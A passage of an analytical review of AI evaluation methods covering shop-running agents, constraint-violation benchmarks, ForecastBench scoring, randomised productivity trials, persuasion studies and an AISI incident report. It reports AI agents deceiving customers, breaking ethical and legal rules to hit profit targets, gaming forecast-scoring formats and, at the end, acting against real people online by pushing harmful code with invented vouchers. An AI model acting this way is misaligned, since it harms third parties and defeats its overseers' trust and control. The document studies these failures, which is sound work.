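Both companies have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic sells the model, and Andon Labs sells evaluations whose value depends on finding what standard audits miss. Readers can check whether the quoted emails and reasoning support the accusation, which makes this conflict of interest less of a problem.

### Real shops

Real customers can be much more inventive than simulated ones, which follow a program. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Andon Labs and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop could go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and it lost money over time. Anthropic later recounted that employees goaded the model into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and that at one point it claimed to be a human wearing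 a blue blazer.

A second shop, in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, also did badly in December 2025. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agent started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

In both shops, staff could talk the agent into bad deals, a weakness that a simulated year of polite refund requests might not reveal. However, a real balance is harder to interpret because it depends on how many customers try to trick the agent for fun. No other model faced the same customers in the same month, so the loss is weak evidence of how Claude Sonnet 3.7 compares with its competitors. Andon Labs used its experience with real machines to design the second version of Vending-Bench, including its dishonest suppliers and unreliable deliveries.

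The choice of financial measure also matters. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines run by agents built on six language models, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, which the report distinguishes from profits. Selling tungsten cubes below cost raises sales and lowers profit, so an agent judged on sales would have a reason to sell more of them this way. People also restocked the machines for a fee, which makes the agents' contribution harder to isolate than in the simulation.

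These shops ran on models from 2025, which are much weaker than those at the top of the leaderboard. Real trading brings difficulties of its own, but we can't tell from these shops whether a model that makes $15,000 in the simulation would make money running a shop in an office.

### Counting the target and the rules separately

Andon Labs could make the balance reflect misconduct by charging for it, for instance by deducting unpaid refunds at the end of the year or fining an agent for each lie. But a fine only puts a price on breaking a rule. If a lie saves an agent $200 and costs it $50 in fines, lying still raises its score, and the final balance doesn't show whether it traded honestly or lied and paid the fine. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result about unmeasured tasks suggests that leaving conduct out of the score is no better.

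*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) measures rule-breaking in its own right. In each of its 40 scenarios, an agent has a multi-step job and a performance target that it can reach more easily by ignoring an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Each scenario has two versions, one in which the agent is ordered to achieve the result and one in which it is only under pressure from the target. Comparing them helps separate obedience from a willingness to break rules unprompted, which isn't possible with Vending-Bench's single set of instructions.

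The twelve models tested broke constraints in 1.3% to 71.4% of cases, with nine of them between 30% and 50%. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the most capable models in the study, had the highest rate. When asked separately, models often identified their own actions as unethical. Opus 5's remark about the Sherman Act and Fable 5's about price-fixing fit the same pattern. Teaching a model the rules will therefore not be enough if it can already identify them and still breaks them to reach a target.

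Reporting target hits and rule violations separately can also change which model looks better. Suppose one model hits its target in 80 of 100 runs but breaks a rule in 40 of those 80, while another hits it in 60 of 100 and breaks a rule in 5 of those 60. The first model leads by 20 runs on target hits alone, but the second hits the target without breaking a rule in 55 runs, compared with 40 for the first. An employer who would be liable for the violations should prefer the second model.

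Counting rule violations is harder than measuring the bank balance. The balance needs no interpretation, but someone has to judge whether a sales pitch was a lie or whether matching a rival's price was collusion. A conduct score therefore needs the same checks as any other score that depends on a grader's judgment.

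## ForecastBench and the accuracy of forecasts

Scoring a forecast takes far less judgement than deciding whether a sales pitch was a lie. An AI system states the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, and the scorer then checks whether it did. If the question was still open when the system answered, the system could not have memorised the answer in training or looked it up during the test. Epoch AI notes that ForecastBench, a leading benchmark of this kind, therefore has no risk of training contamination, unlike the coding benchmarks whose solutions models had memorised. A forecaster could still try to change the event itself, for instance by editing a Wikipedia page that a question depends on, but it could rarely change an election result or an interest rate.

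### The Brier score

The usual score for such forecasts is the *Brier score*. It is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave the event, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the forecaster actually believes that the probability is *q*. The score it should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

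The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster reports, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Reporting the true belief therefore gives the best expected score. For a forecaster who believes 0.7, the numbers are:

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 |

A rule that rewards honesty in this way is called a *strictly proper scoring rule*. Counting correct answers is not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects the same score from reporting 51% as from reporting 99%.

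*Calibration* measures whether, for example, events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. An uninformative forecast can be better calibrated than a useful one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a conclave of 100 cardinals. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. This forecast is less well calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better.

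### A prize for first place

When only the top scorer wins a prize, a forecaster can improve its chance of winning by reporting a probability it doesn't believe. If ten forecasters all believe an event has a probability of 0.7 and all report 0.7, they tie, and each has a one in ten chance of winning the prize in a random draw. If one of them reports 1 instead, it wins outright whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, even though its expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30.

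A forecaster that answers 0 or 1 every time would almost certainly lose on a long list of unrelated questions, because the lucky and unlucky answers average out. Real questions are often related, though. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system that in September 2024 predicts American politics in 2025, when many answers depend on who wins the presidential election. In an extreme version, 100 questions all resolve "yes" if one candidate wins and "no" if the other does, and each candidate is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster scores 0.25 whatever happens. One that answers as if a particular candidate were certain to win scores either 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5, but beats every honest forecaster half the time.

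Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted to arranging answers to maximise the chance of winning. Testing many models and keeping the top scorer can favour an overconfident model that happened to guess right, even if the model had no such strategy. Testing over several separate periods makes this less likely, unless the same election decides the answers in all of them.

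### How ForecastBench scores its questions

Even a score that has not been gamed means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions ask whether the sun will rise. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tries to correct the benchmark's scores for question difficulty.

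*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines ForecastBench's public code and data. Each round has 250 *market questions*, which come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and 250 *dataset questions*, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and records of armed conflict. On market questions, forecasters see the market's probability from ten days before their answers are due.

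For each market question, the benchmark subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the due date from the forecaster's Brier score. If the price was 60%, a forecaster said 80% and the event happened, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from how forecasters did on them. Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated with true skill at 0.91, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score.

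ForecastBench calculates its published *Brier Index* by adding the average difficulty of the questions back to the adjusted score and converting the result *x* into (1 − √*x*) × 100. A forecaster with perfect foresight would score 100, and one who always gave a probability of 50% would score about 50.

The human standard comes from 39 *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. They answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the benchmark uses their median answer. So far 57 of the market questions and 521 of the dataset questions have resolved. The overall score gives the two types equal weight, so each market question counts about nine times as much as each dataset question.

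### The claim of parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for evidence, combines forecasts from several models and uses another model to determine the final answer. In tests comparing each system's accuracy with that of the superforecasters, the *p*-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

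A high *p*-value means that the data don't rule out equal accuracy, which can happen because two forecasters are equally good or because there are too few questions to tell them apart. In Dominus's figures for market questions, for example, Cassi's adjusted score is −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055) and the superforecasters' is −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016). If the errors are treated as independent, Cassi could be anywhere from about 0.029 better than the superforecasters to 0.020 worse. Both of those differences are larger than the superforecasters' lead over the market.

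The institute reasonably cautions that the intervals overlap substantially and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also treats market questions as the better test of human-like skill, because dataset questions reward looking up data and working out base rates, where language models have an obvious advantage. Seventeen entries were ahead of the superforecasters on its preliminary ranking, which uses only dataset questions.

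### Objections to the human standard

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days later, objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, though they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is right that the benchmark leaves out much of how superforecasters work.

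The Forecasting Research Institute had already acknowledged that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time, and it announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replies that another single round would fix this only temporarily.

The age of the forecasts doesn't clearly favour the AI systems. Humans and AI systems answered different questions, so on market questions they are compared by how far each beat the market. If market prices have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because AI systems now trade in those markets, recent entrants have a harder benchmark to beat. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* argued that comparing a crowd's median with a single model also favours the humans, because the median usually beats the crowd's individual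 members. That objection applies less to Cassi, which combines several models.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and by its own account relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better. For example, they put the chance of a September 2025 cut at 100% when the market was in the low 90s. But the gap on that one decision is small, since a price of 92% gives a Brier score of 0.0064 against a perfect 0. Someone taking a gamble would also have said 100%, so only a long record of such forecasts would show better judgement.

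### Copying the market price

Good Judgment's most serious objection is that an entrant may do well by repeating the price it was shown. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. Dominus calculated what copying is worth on market questions:

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Even odds every time | about 50 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
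| ForecastBench's own model runs, with the price | 68.1 |
| Exact copy of the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

A program that only copies the market price from its prompt closes about four fifths of the accuracy gap between always forecasting 50% and the superforecasters' forecasts. ForecastBench's own models gained about 16 points from seeing the price, but they would have scored better by submitting it unchanged.

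The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Copying the market price is sensible for anyone who just wants the best available probability, but it's impossible on questions without a market, where users most need a forecaster. A Brier Index of 70 doesn't show whether a system could forecast those questions well.

According to Dominus, 442 of 527 forecasters scored significantly worse than the market price they were given, and none scored significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. The count of 442 is probably too high.

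First, the test used the price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the one forecasters saw. Over 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. Someone who copied the older price perfectly would therefore score about 0.0076 worse and could count as significantly worse than "the price they were given". A fairer comparison in the same analysis is between the published scores and the 70.9 that copying would earn. Most ranked entries (204 of 273, or 75%) still did no better than copying, though this count does not allow for luck.

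Dominus also doesn't say whether the 527 exclude the benchmark's runs in which models never saw a price. Those runs score about the same as forecasting 50% on every question, so if they were included, nearly all of them would count as losing to the price, though a model shouldn't be faulted for losing to a price it wasn't shown.

The finding that nobody clearly beat the market needs similar care. Without the correction, only Cassi (*p* = 0.004) and the superforecasters (*p* = 0.017) beat it significantly at the usual 5% level. Dominus considers it fair to leave both uncorrected because other people had named them before the analysis. That reasoning holds for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose before their questions resolved, but it is weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it was already leading on much of the same data. However, both beat the older price, which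 is the one they saw, by more than these figures suggest.

A close match with the market price does not prove that a forecaster copied it. In one anonymous entry, 67% of forecasts fell within half a percentage point of the market price. But half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, so an independent forecaster would often come close to the price too. Dominus therefore claims only that the forecasts resemble the market prices.

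Paleka and colleagues suggest openly giving systems the crowd's forecast and scoring how much they improve on it. ForecastBench's adjusted score does roughly this for market questions, since a system that copies the due-date market price scores exactly zero. The published index doesn't show that zero point, and it shifts with the mix of questions. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their lead over the market hadn't changed.

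Trading profit is another measure that a forecaster can't raise by copying the market price, because a trader who agrees with the price has no reason to trade. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the company FutureSearch made 6% on a $100,000 portfolio in about three months, and that a developer of another system, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. These results are impressive, but bots that lose money get much less publicity.

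### Professionals and bots on Metaculus

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests that avoid several of these problems. In its spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the bots' questions while the questions were live. The professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, but Metaculus hid those forecasts from the bots. It also chose the ten bots on the opposing team based on their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't influence the choice.

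The head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bot team and the human team gave to what actually happened. The bots averaged −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), which isn't significantly different from zero (*p* = 0.247). That is roughly the score the bots would get on one question if they gave the outcome 50% and the humans gave it 50.6%. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, about as if they had given 50% and the humans 61%. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

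Bots also gained points by exploiting the format of some questions. These questions had whole-number answers, such as a count of aircraft deliveries, but Metaculus had set them up as if any value were possible. A bot could submit a distribution with a spike at each whole number and nothing in between. If the spikes fit the same probability into half the width, the bot scores 100 × ln 2, or about 69, points more than it would with a smooth curve, even though its forecast contains no more information about the number of deliveries. People had to draw their curves on a screen, which made this impractical for them. Metaculus now converts such questions when it discovers the problem.

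On 5 September 2026, a bot won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and AI systems. Other bots came second and fifth. In the spring Cup, two humans had finished ahead of the best bot. Astral Codex Ten reported in July that forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning in the summer.

| | ForecastBench market questions | Metaculus professionals and bots | Metaculus Cup |
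|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Median of 39 superforecasters in 2024 | Team of ten professionals in early 2026 | Anyone who entered in summer 2026 |
| AI systems | Best of 273 ranked entries | Team of ten, chosen on other questions | Individual bots |
| What counts | One forecast | The forecast when the question closes | Accuracy for as long as the question is open |
| Result | Cassi slightly ahead | Professionals slightly ahead | Bots first, second and fifth |

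The results differ partly because the bots faced different opponents. The Hindustan Times notes that the people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters and don't compete as a team. The Cup also rewards staying closest to the right answer for the longest time, which favours a program that can reread the news at any hour. The bots also had the benefit of several more months of model development by the time of the Cup.

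Luck matters a lot in a contest with about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants. Only two of the top ten humans from the spring Cup were in the top ten partway through the summer Cup. The winner, Jeffrey Liang, built his bot in under 150 hours and beat four startups that had raised over $15 million between them. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, likens recent tournament successes to exhibition results, not to stringent head-to-head contests. The professional tournament is better evidence about the best humans, and it shows a gap that had nearly closed by April.

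All of these contests favour questions that resolve soon. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that the benchmark's resolved questions lean towards the shortest horizons, and the Cup covers four months. Conditional questions, such as how a law would affect crime rates if it passed, are harder to score because there is no outcome to check if the law fails. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* holds that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions, but reports that systems did significantly worse on conditional ones about a year earlier.

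### Replaying past questions

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so developers often test a system on questions that have already resolved and try to restrict it to what people knew at the time. This brings back the problem that open questions avoid. Paleka and colleagues describe three ways in which the answer can leak:

- **The choice of question.** Someone in 2021 might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A system that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can deduce that she didn't, because she would have turned 100 only in 2026 and the question already has an answer. At least 3.8% of one dataset and 10% of another had flaws of this general type.
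- **The search engine.** A search limited to dates before October 2024 returned a page, supposedly from January, that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Even correctly dated results can leak, since today's search engine ranks old pages by what later turned out to matter.
- **The model's memory.** Developers' stated cutoff dates are approximate. GPT-4o denied knowing of a meeting between Biden and Xi in November 2023, then gave its date once the prompt stated a later cutoff. This may have been a good guess, as newspapers had discussed the visit in October.

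Telling a model to forget an outcome doesn't solve the last problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses and outside research, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier score when models had to pretend not to know the outcome. The review also casts doubt on claims of superhuman forecasting that rest on replayed questions. For example, Phan and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0934 against the human crowd's 0.0952 on 177 such questions, but an informal check on different questions didn't reproduce the result.

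*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the live web with a fixed archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments. Each question comes from a resolved Polymarket market and has its own cutoff date, and the database returns only material written before that date. To prevent models from recalling the outcomes, the researchers used nine models that all predate the test period. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of them, with the best falling from 0.234 to 0.179. It worsened forecasts about whether a song would top the charts, where models wrongly treated fans' excitement as evidence.

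The archive works well at preventing leaks through search, but the choice of questions still gives away some information about the answers. Ye and colleagues kept only markets for which the archive held strong evidence for the correct outcome. This makes the archive more reliable for a system being tested than it would have been for a forecaster at the time, which probably exaggerates the benefit of searching.

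They also balanced the set so that about half of the answers were "yes", compared with only 17% of the resolved markets in the original pool. A forecaster that gave every question a 17% chance would score 0.14 on the original pool and 0.36 on the balanced set, which is worse than answering 50% throughout. The scores are useful for comparing a model with and without the archive, but they are a poor guide to its accuracy on questions as they actually arise. The published results also don't show whether any model beat the market price at the cutoff, so it is unclear whether the archive gave the models any information that traders didn't already have.

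## Randomised trials in which impressions and outcomes differ

A system can forecast well or write good code and still be of little use to the people who work with it. Measuring its usefulness means comparing what people achieve with it to what they would have achieved without it, but nobody can observe both for the same task. Users therefore rely on impressions, such as "this saved me an hour". A randomised trial instead decides by chance who uses the system, or on which tasks, and compares the results with and without it.

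### Experienced developers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real bug reports and feature requests they wanted to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

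The outcome was the total working time per task, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. The table scales the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 |
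| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The 95% interval for the measured time is 102 to 139 minutes, so the developers were probably slower with AI. Yet after months of using it, they still believed it had saved them a fifth of their time.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. They could compare a task with similar ones from the past, but they never did the same task both with AI and without it. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for speed.

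When AI was allowed, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour of work they had forecast. Measuring productivity by lines of code would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion, that AI made them much more productive.

### What the coin flip protects

The coin flip kept developers from choosing which tasks to use AI for. If they had chosen, they might have saved it for tasks they found tedious or hard, and any difference in time could have come from the tasks rather than from AI. Because they defined each task before the flip, they also couldn't make AI look better by splitting one job into three.

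Random assignment balances the two groups only on average. In this trial, the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. The raw times were 34% longer with AI, but the estimate fell to 19% after Becker and colleagues adjusted for the forecasts.

The developers also knew whether they were allowed AI, and they logged their own hours. Screen recordings were a partial check on both, and revealed three cases of cheating in 54 recordings. Randomising within a group of volunteers also doesn't establish what would happen to other people. These projects were large, old and very familiar to the developers, and Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with big gains on new projects or unfamiliar code.

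### The follow-up, and the tasks that never entered it

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks developers probably work faster with AI now than in early 2025. The 19% slowdown therefore shouldn't be quoted as current.

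METR also considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty hours without it.

Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and two that each take twenty hours without AI but two hours with it. Using AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks to the trial, the measured saving is zero. Random assignment can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks submitted.

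Some developers also abandoned tasks after learning that they would have to do them without AI, which makes the comparison less reliable even among submitted tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the selection bias worse. It thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup.

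Self-reports remain far more optimistic. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, which would mean 67% less time per task. Respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, although the first trial measured a slowdown at about that time. These results don't strictly conflict, because the survey respondents were different people and were estimating value rather than speed. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind.

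### From lines of code to software that people use

Companies usually measure activity rather than time on fixed tasks. Two large non-randomised studies show how much the results then depend on which activities are counted.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

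Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared each developer's change after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. If an adopter goes from 20 pull requests to 36 (1.8 times) while coworkers go from 10 to 12 (1.2 times), the estimated effect is 1.8/1.2 = 1.5 times. This method gives their main estimate, 1.46 times. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, put the average effect of adoption at about 1.14 and 1.18 times, and neither result was significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

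All of these estimates assume that, without AI, adopters would have followed the same path as their colleagues. A developer who starts using AI in the same month they begin an easy new project would break that assumption. Random assignment would make such coincidences equally likely in both groups.

A public target also gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. That doesn't seem to have happened, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine changes. But in METR's first trial, developers wrote more lines with AI for the same amount of planned work, so a longer pull request may not be more valuable. He and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't show how valuable the added code was.

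The count of merged pull requests also did not reflect a large change in how the company checked its code. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but is weak evidence about slower damage, such as the poor maintainability that led METR's reviewers to reject working patches.

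Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect further in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today use it privately. The table shows the estimated effects of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

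| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company could therefore report a gain of 180% in commits or 30% in releases from the same developers. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human work that AI doesn't speed up. In their model, each stage combines what the previous stage delivers (*X*) with human effort (*H*). If both equal 1 before AI, the values they fitted give an output of

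*Y* = (0.75 *X*⁻³ + 0.25 *H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *H* stays at 1, *Y* can never exceed the cube root of 4, about 1.59, however much code arrives from the previous stage. Autocomplete raised lines of code to 3.28 times their previous level. Passing that increase through the model's five stages gives multiples of 1.54, 1.30, 1.19, 1.13 and finally 1.09 for releases, close to the measured 1.10. The model's two parameters were chosen to fit these data, so the match isn't independent support for the model. A release with twice as many improvements still counts as one release, so the real loss between stages may be smaller than it looks.

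The gap between activity and use is even larger. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet total use of each month's new apps in their first three months was flat or falling, as measured by ratings on Apple's store and downloads on Google's and Chrome's. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. These trends cover whole marketplaces, so they can't show whether the little-used apps are the ones written with AI. Demirer and colleagues also can't tell poor apps from good ones that nobody has found yet, and downloads don't capture software that companies write for themselves.

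### Novices in a laboratory

Counting only finished work has its own drawback when very few people finish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people with almost no laboratory experience carry out tasks that model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 of 153 participants access to leading models as well as the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions without human guidance. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

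Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If one more person with the models had succeeded and one fewer without them, the group with the models would have had the higher rate.

With nine completions, the trial can't rule out that the models more than doubled a novice's chances. Hong and colleagues designed it to detect a rise in the completion rate from 18.8% without the models to 40.4% with them, and that ratio of 2.15 lies inside the interval. But only 4 of the 77 people with the models succeeded, so the true rate is probably no more than about 13%, and these models didn't enable most novices to complete the work in eight weeks.

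The group with models seemed to make somewhat more partial progress. In cell culture, one of the three core tasks, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (*p* = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in the trial and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). They devised the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

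Benchmark scores in the same field may measure the models accurately and still be poor proxies for what a beginner can do with them. Leading models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge, protocol design and troubleshooting, which suggests a much larger benefit than novices got in the laboratory. But those tests put expert-written questions directly to the model, whereas a novice in the laboratory had to know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer and then do the work by hand. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences in one task, and 40% of the participants with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis.

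Between the second week and the eighth, participants with access to the models came to think the models helped them less, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Stated opinions and real donations

Studies of persuasion usually ask people how strongly they agree with a statement before and after a conversation. Participants lose nothing by saying they agree, and some may give the answer they think the researchers want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) therefore also includes an experiment in which people could give away money.

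The researchers randomly assigned participants to chat by text with an AI system, a professional canvasser or, as a control, a chatbot that didn't try to persuade them. In the opinion experiment, canvassers raised agreement with a policy by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale relative to the control, and AI raised it by about 12.8 points. In the donation experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

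AI's effect was therefore about three times the canvassers' on donations, compared with about twice on opinions. The outcome measure may not fully explain this difference, because the donation experiment also used only the best-performing model, with instructions tailored to fundraising. The ratio of three is imprecise, since the canvassers' effect could plausibly be as low as 1.5 pence or as high as 11.6. The gap of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

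A donation is closer to a hard endpoint than an opinion rating, but the timing of a measurement can matter as much as whether it involves money. This donation was small, came from money the researchers had just provided, and was made minutes after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. They offered a new chance to give about four and a half months after the donation experiment, and found no detectable effect of either AI or canvassers. Across the three opinion experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4.

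Participants were also poor judges of whether their partner was telling the truth. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up correlated at only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. A user survey on honesty would therefore have shown almost none of the difference in accuracy between partners.

### Cost, delay and outdated models

Trials of this kind need a lot of money, time and participants. At $150 an hour, 246 two-hour tasks come to about $74,000 in developers' pay alone, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid canvassers £140 an hour. The laboratory participants attended an average of 37 sessions each, roughly 22,600 hours in total, which produced nine completions. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5% to 10% would need about 430 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

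Delay is harder to fix with money. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Most of the work used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 came out two weeks before the trial ended, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 by publication. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate of what leading models make possible. Waiting for more meaningful outcomes, such as whether an opinion lasts ten months, makes the tested models even older by the time results appear.

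METR is considering several changes to its study design. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more developers to work without AI. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but would be less realistic than letting them do their own work. METR could also randomise whole developers, assigning each to use AI for all tasks or none. That would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but it would need more participants for the same precision. People who dislike giving up AI for half their tasks would also be even less willing to give it up for all of them.

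## Unauthorised actions in tests, and whether conduct carries over to use

A trial can estimate an average effect from a few hundred tasks because every task yields a time or a score. An agent's harmful acts are harder to measure because most runs contain none. An evaluator who sees none in a test still has to work out how many to expect when millions of people use the same model.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

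In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, was comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a hacking challenge. Seven models made 122 runs between them. On 28 July AISI's security staff saw data leaving a test machine through an anonymising network and stopped every run within about an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs had acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

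AISI had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, so they hadn't broken out of anything to get online. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity in released products. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the runs.

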